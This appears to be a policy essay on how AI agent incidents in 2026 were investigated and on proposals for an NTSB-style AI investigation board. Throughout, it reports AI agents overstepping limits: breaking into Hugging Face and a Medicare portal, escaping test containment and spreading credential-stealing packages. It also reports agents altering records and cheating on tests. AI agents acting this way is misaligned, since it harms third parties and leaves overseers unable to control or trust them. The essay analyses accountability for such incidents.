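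The reviewers planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, and about 200 more when they asked for a wider selection. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

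OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR estimates that the final set of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The tracing test let reviewers who couldn't search OpenAI's servers measure how much they were missing. If the review had ended on schedule, its transcripts would have left out most of the attack.

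The review still had weaknesses. The agents had altered some of the records, and the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although copies of that model had joined the attack. The reviewers noticed no case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident they would have caught one.

OpenAI used its right to redact the reviewers' report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers say that, apart from the cuts they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

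METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers worried that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admit that these concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The reviewers think the exercise set "an excellent precedent". Some critics praised the reviewers' work but objected that OpenAI had demanded restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. These critics wanted outsiders to have the NTSB's level of access and full editorial control, and a law requiring this if companies would not agree.

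OpenAI called the review independent. That fairly describes the analysis, since the three researchers drew their own conclusions, but not the terms they worked under. The researchers have a point about the precedent. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and it did so nine days after discovering what its agents had done. But the next company to have an incident can also cite the redaction clause and the list of excluded subjects as precedent.

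### The review and a safety investigation

An NTSB air accident investigation is a useful comparison because the board also depends on help from the companies involved.

| | METR and Redwood review | NTSB air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI, which asked for the review | Congress, which requires the board to investigate every civil aviation accident |
| Scope | Seven questions and a set of dates agreed with OpenAI | Whatever the board thinks relevant, including management and regulators |
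| Power to compel | None; the reviewers requested data and interviews | Subpoenas that a federal court can enforce |
| Preservation of evidence | OpenAI kept the systems and supplied copies of records | The airline must preserve wreckage and records until the board takes custody |
| Control of the text | The reviewers wrote it; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Staff draft it and board members approve it; companies can propose findings |
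| Publication | Six weeks after the attack, with 30 raw excerpts | Usually 12 to 18 months after the accident, with a public file of evidence |
| Follow-up | Outside the scope | Recommendations, which the Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days |

The review was much faster, which matters when a company may be training its next model within weeks. The reviewers' lack of legal powers also hindered them less than one might expect, because OpenAI supplied more data when they showed that they needed it. But the review would have ended if OpenAI had stopped cooperating, whereas the NTSB could still subpoena Boeing's witnesses after the company broke the agency's rules.

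A sound investigation can still involve redaction. The NTSB, for example, can't release cockpit recordings, because Congress decided to protect them long before any particular crash. OpenAI, however, chose what to remove after reading a draft about its own agents.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, as Sibenco notes in its account of that summer's incidents. Anthropic investigated the break-ins itself.

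The reruns and retraining in Anthropic's September assessment were more powerful than any method METR could use on OpenAI's main model. They also helped lead Anthropic to a less comfortable answer than the one it gave in July.

A company can evidently criticise itself in public, but Anthropic chose which experiments to run, and an outsider who suspects a different cause would need its help to test it. De Havilland's engineers were also honest, but they were wrong about the Comet.

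### The Australian health portal

Some organisations don't learn that they have had an incident until the developer tells them. On 18 June, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

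The Australian government did not detect the breach. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally. It found it while reviewing past tests and training runs.
2. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for security tips.
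3. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.
4. On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
5. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It said it had spent the last four weeks of that period "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

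The need to check facts justifies delaying a final report, but not a warning. The NTSB issues urgent recommendations without waiting to determine a probable cause. Services Australia had no reason to close the gap in its portal or save that day's logs until the email arrived.

No law set a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone and would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In another case, OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site to swap tips on cheating in tests. The company did not say when it had learned of this, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, Fortune (2026) reported.

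The government ordered a "rapid review" of the Medicare breach. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including the national signals intelligence agency and Services Australia itself (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Services Australia knew the portal best, but it also had to explain why nobody had noticed the intrusion. A safety investigator would have taken evidence from Services Australia without including it in the investigation team.

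On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting. It did not publish the findings, so the public got a list of changes without the facts behind them, as the Supreme Court of Canada had feared in the Krever case. Outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations deal with what went wrong at Services Australia. They know about the daily inbox check and the nine days largely because of press reports and a senator's request for documents.

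A criminal court is unlikely to examine the incidents. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### Questions outside the terms

These investigations established a good deal about what the agents did, and in the Hugging Face case outsiders checked much of it. The public knows far less about the decisions of the people running the tests.

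On 27 June, eleven days before the main attack began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and those on call decided the test did not need to stop. Axios reported, based on OpenAI's account, that a month earlier another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

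The NTSB would probably have spent a lot of time on that decision, as it did on Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two. It would have wanted to know what the staff on call had seen, whether they had the authority to stop a test, and how many false alarms they had handled that month. Without those answers, it's hard to say whether they were careless or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The date fell within the period of the METR and Redwood review, but none of the review's seven questions covered the decision, and the agreement excluded safeguards. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account and whatever checks its paid advisers made.

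The review also could not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. The reviewers returned to OpenAI's premises three days later and published on 26 August, four weeks before Australians heard about the breach. OpenAI had agreed the terms in July, before it found the breach, so it can't have written them to hide it. But the terms gave the reviewers no reason to ask about other incidents, and a pattern would have made a single bad test a much less convincing explanation. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

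Training was also outside the review's scope, so the reviewers could not investigate one possible explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents on the message board took on work that other agents assigned to them, including work they recognised as outside their task. One researcher told the reviewers that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which METR thinks could explain this. If so, OpenAI might be able to prevent a repeat by changing the training.

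## The case for and against a no-blame investigator for AI

No American agency had a specific duty to investigate the AI agent incidents of 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic decided who could examine their models and on what terms. By November, members of both parties in Congress had introduced bills to create a federal board that would investigate such incidents without deciding liability.

### Three proposals

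Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the board would investigate "without assigning legal fault or liability". It would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and gaps in government oversight. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists, and could subpoena witnesses.

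The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would also set up a voluntary system for reporting near misses anonymously.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks. This board also could not regulate anyone or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing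 incidents. Both articles list the board's powers and limits, but neither mentions subpoenas.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, made a broader proposal in The Guardian in September, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They want a federal body like the NTSB that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would allow investigations only after clear triggers, limit each one to the incident, shield some confidential information, and give one agency priority so that companies don't face overlapping investigations.

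The two bills are mainly about cybersecurity, so either board could probably investigate an agent that broke into a hospital's network, but perhaps not one that gave thousands of patients dangerous advice without hacking anything. Even the Hugging Face attack, one of the incidents that prompted Markey's bill, might be a borderline case under it, because the company is private and may not count as critical infrastructure.

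Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and supporters of either board will have to reintroduce their bill in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

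The United States has already tried a no-blame investigator for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of what became the Cyber Safety Review Board, which PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes as modelled on the NTSB. Its members were senior officials and security specialists from private companies, who served alongside their ordinary jobs and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

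The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used inside a huge number of other programs. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The third, in 2024, covered an intrusion at Microsoft in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it.

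Microsoft publicly suggested how the hackers got the key, then found it had no evidence for this explanation. It corrected its statement only after the board repeatedly asked about it. Outside investigators can evidently improve a company's account without a subpoena if the company cooperates, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

Senators discussed this weakness at a hearing in January 2024, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for subpoenas because companies have a "profit motive to protect" some information. Another witness disagreed. The newspaper also noted that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate, since security specialists move between government and industry. The board's deputy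 chair was a Google executive, and another member took over that role for the review of Microsoft, Google's competitor. A board of part-time members from industry may therefore lose some of its best people when it examines the biggest companies. Full-time members would largely avoid this problem, although some would still have former employers in the industry.

The board also had little control over what it investigated. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers got into several federal departments, including Homeland Security, but it reviewed Log4j instead. That may have been reasonable, since others had already studied SolarWinds, but a department that was itself breached should not decide what an investigator examines.

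In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never reported on it. Homeland Security's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have established the board in statute, with outside members serving two-year terms in a personal capacity, but Congress did not pass it.

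Markey's bill would fix more of these flaws than the ROOT CAUSE Act. Both would establish their boards in statute, but Markey's would also give its board subpoena power and members with fixed terms. The ROOT CAUSE Act would set rules on conflicts of interest, but its board would sit inside CISA and might have to investigate a failure by CISA itself. Congress tried to avoid that kind of conflict when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. Fixed terms don't fully protect board members, though. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown.

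### What would start an investigation

A developer may be the only one who knows that its agent has broken into a system, whereas a plane crash is obvious to everyone. Australia's health department could not have asked anyone to investigate the Medicare breach before OpenAI's email arrived. An AI investigator therefore needs a law that requires developers to report incidents.

The EU has one. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, the difficulty is that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models inside them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of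 the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Nothing on the public record suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading of the law, OpenAI may have had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

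The Commission reads the law more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and so does a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Neither document binds a court. LawAI thinks the broader reading is right, because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it can't see for itself. LawAI also argues that the wording covers attacks by a model as well as on one, since the guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment.

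A second gap is that the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part, and this probably gives a better basis for a duty to report. The duty would have been much less certain if only internal models had been involved.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of programs, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

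California's SB 53 has similar problems. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model has to be reported only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't easily judge. The report can be a "short and plain" description, and the law doesn't authorize the state's emergency office to order a technical investigation. The governor has asked officials to recommend changes.

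Members of Congress have proposed several national reporting duties:

| Bill | What developers would report | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts to evade human oversight, within seven days of discovery | Models that the Commerce Department designates |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious safety incidents | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop |
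| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, alongside general transparency reports | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations |

Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* gives the details of the first bill. The second, a bipartisan bill, would also require companies to be able to shut their models down, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives the second bill's thresholds and its maximum penalty of $20 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, gives that bill's threshold. A milder bill from June, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up a voluntary programme instead.

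A seven-day deadline could have made a real difference to the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 19 August, a week before METR published its review of the Hugging Face attack. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would have had to decide whether to tell Australia. The duty to report would also have applied only if an agent reading files on a foreign statistics portal met the bill's definition.

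Size thresholds could also miss capable models. LawAI expects training methods to become efficient enough that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations could soon do more than today's best models. It therefore recommends that California require large developers to report incidents and near misses involving any of their general-purpose models, and that the state base this duty on observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls.

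Developers may still interpret any definition narrowly if reporting brings them only trouble. LawAI suggests protecting those who report from some penalties, as aviation does. That seems reasonable for near misses, but less so if a company could escape a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

### Do AI incidents have enough in common?

A standing investigator is most useful if incidents share preventable causes. The NTSB can compare a new crash with thousands of old ones, whereas an AI board might get only a few serious cases a year. The models involved would have had different training, and developers would replace them so soon that a finding about one model's behavior could be out of date before the board published it.

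The causes outside the model look more alike. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, agents found a way out of tests that should have kept them isolated. Nobody was watching Anthropic's tests in real time, and OpenAI's staff saw a warning but let the test continue. Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also announced containment failures that summer, according to LawAI (2026). The institute is a government body that doesn't sell models, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. An investigator with access to all four organisations could check whether the same kinds of safeguard had failed, which none of them could do alone.

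These cases may look similar partly because people have mostly looked for them in security tests. A board that also collected near misses from ordinary business use might find a less consistent pattern, which would be useful to know. Even a few cases can justify an investigation, as two Comet crashes did for one that changed how engineers thought about pressurised cabins.

Critics can also object that AI has no settled safety standards. An aviation investigator can often check people's actions against a rule or an established practice, but there is no agreement on how many alarms should stop an AI test or who should have the authority to stop it.

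An investigator doesn't need a standard to explain what caused an incident, and investigations can help create one. Britain's railway inspectors spent decades urging companies to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes, which work on every carriage. Parliament made them compulsory only in 1889, after runaway carriages at Armagh killed 80 people. That delay is a discouraging precedent for AI, which changes every few months.

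### Can developers investigate themselves?

Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers decide how to test their models, how to disclose incidents and what outsiders learn. Developers also have lawsuits and customers to worry about. Inviting outsiders in only partly solves this problem. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as public release.

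Anthropic withdrew some of its early conclusions, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to. OpenAI now supports national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

It is harder to answer the objection that a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand these systems. A board that hired from those companies would face the same conflicts of interest as an inquiry choosing assessors, and government salaries would make recruitment harder. One of the November bills would create a pilot programme for CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, but a pilot is unlikely to recruit enough of them.

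The NTSB's party system is a partial answer, since a developer's engineers could explain their model while the board's own staff did the analysis. The METR and Redwood review also suggests that a small team can accomplish a lot, but the review depended on free use of OpenAI's models. A federal board shouldn't accept free use of models from a company it is investigating, so it would need a large computing budget. It would also need the power to make a developer run experiments under its supervision, because it couldn't rerun an incident with only a subpoena for documents.

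### Compelling evidence without assigning blame

The summer of 2026 shows why a board would need legal powers. House members asked OpenAI to hand over its internal logs of the Hugging Face attack by 24 August. The company supplied some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones.

A promise not to assign blame might make people more open, but the evidence for this in aviation and medicine comes mostly from practitioners. AI engineers may also have different fears from pilots, who can lose a licence or face a manslaughter charge. An engineer at an AI company may worry more about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about their shares in the company losing value. Keeping interviews out of court would do little to ease either worry. A law for AI incidents should probably also override confidentiality agreements and protect witnesses from retaliation by their employers.

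Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, thinks the priority should be to make developers pay for the damage they cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He wants AI companies to face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If no-blame investigations replaced lawsuits, developers would have less reason to be careful.

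No-blame inquiries don't have to replace lawsuits, since airlines and manufacturers already face both the NTSB and the courts. A public account of the facts might help people who didn't know that an AI agent had harmed them. The important choice is which parts of an AI accident board's work a claimant could use in court. As with aircraft accidents, the law could protect interviews but leave existing records available. For AI, those records would be transcripts, logs and emails.

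A detailed public account of how an agent escaped could help another agent do the same or reveal training methods to competitors. If the military or an intelligence agency used the model, the government would have secrets to protect as well. Arnold and Llerena accept that some information needs legal protection, and the ROOT CAUSE Act would set rules for sensitive material. The board should see everything and decide what to withhold from the public, whereas in the METR review the company under investigation made the cuts. A government board might still be tempted to hide the government's own mistakes, so some members of Congress would need access to the full version.

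Some incidents will also be crimes. If someone deliberately uses an AI agent to rob a bank, the police should lead the investigation. American aviation law already gives the FBI priority when the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime. With AI, it may take time to tell whether an incident was an intentional crime. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A new law would need to let cases pass between the police and the board in either direction, and to preserve the same evidence for both.

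### Would anyone act on the findings?

The NTSB can send a recommendation to the FAA, which can order every airline to follow it. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so an AI investigation board would mostly advise the companies it had just investigated.

Companies sometimes take such advice. After the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, Microsoft said it would adopt the board's recommendations and tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. It must have helped that Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government that had criticised it. A developer with fewer government contracts might feel less pressure. Congress could add pressure by requiring developers to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must do for recommendations from the NTSB.

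The board would also have to be fast. If it took as long as the NTSB usually does, a developer could release several new models before the board reported. The board could publish urgent recommendations within weeks, based on what it already knew about safeguards and monitoring, and leave the harder questions about training for the final report.

### Congress, regulators, courts and one-off inquiries

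Congress can already investigate. On 31 July, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called for an investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), and on 9 September Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He accused the company of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the hearing Hawley's subcommittee held on 30 September, which ended without agreement on what to do next.

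Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that Congress should examine systemic failures as a basis for regulation. Congress is well placed to do this because it can turn its conclusions into law. It can also issue subpoenas, and Democrats have promised many of them when they take control in January. But committees don't have laboratories or permanent teams of AI investigators, and their chairs change with elections. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs are already lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own authority. And if a chair has called a company reckless before hearing its evidence, the company's engineers have good reason to speak only through their lawyers.

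A regulator has the advantage that it can order a company to fix the problems the regulator finds. The EU's AI Office is the obvious candidate in Europe, but it would have trouble judging whether its own rules, or its reading of them, had contributed to an incident. In California, LawAI wants the emergency office to be able to compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish what it finds. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. The California proposal could be a useful smaller trial, since many leading American developers have their headquarters in the state.

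Courts can also compel evidence. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The court has to decide whether OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law, so it may never need to find out why the staff on call let the test continue. The two sides could also settle before much evidence becomes public.

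A one-off public inquiry would suit a disaster that involved several companies and government departments, especially if the public wanted to hear from witnesses. Such inquiries can be quick. The presidential commission on the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke up in January 1986, reported that June. It could draw on NASA's engineers and on debris recovered from the sea, but a commission on an AI disaster might find that the developer had deleted the logs, unless a law in force before the incident required it to keep them.
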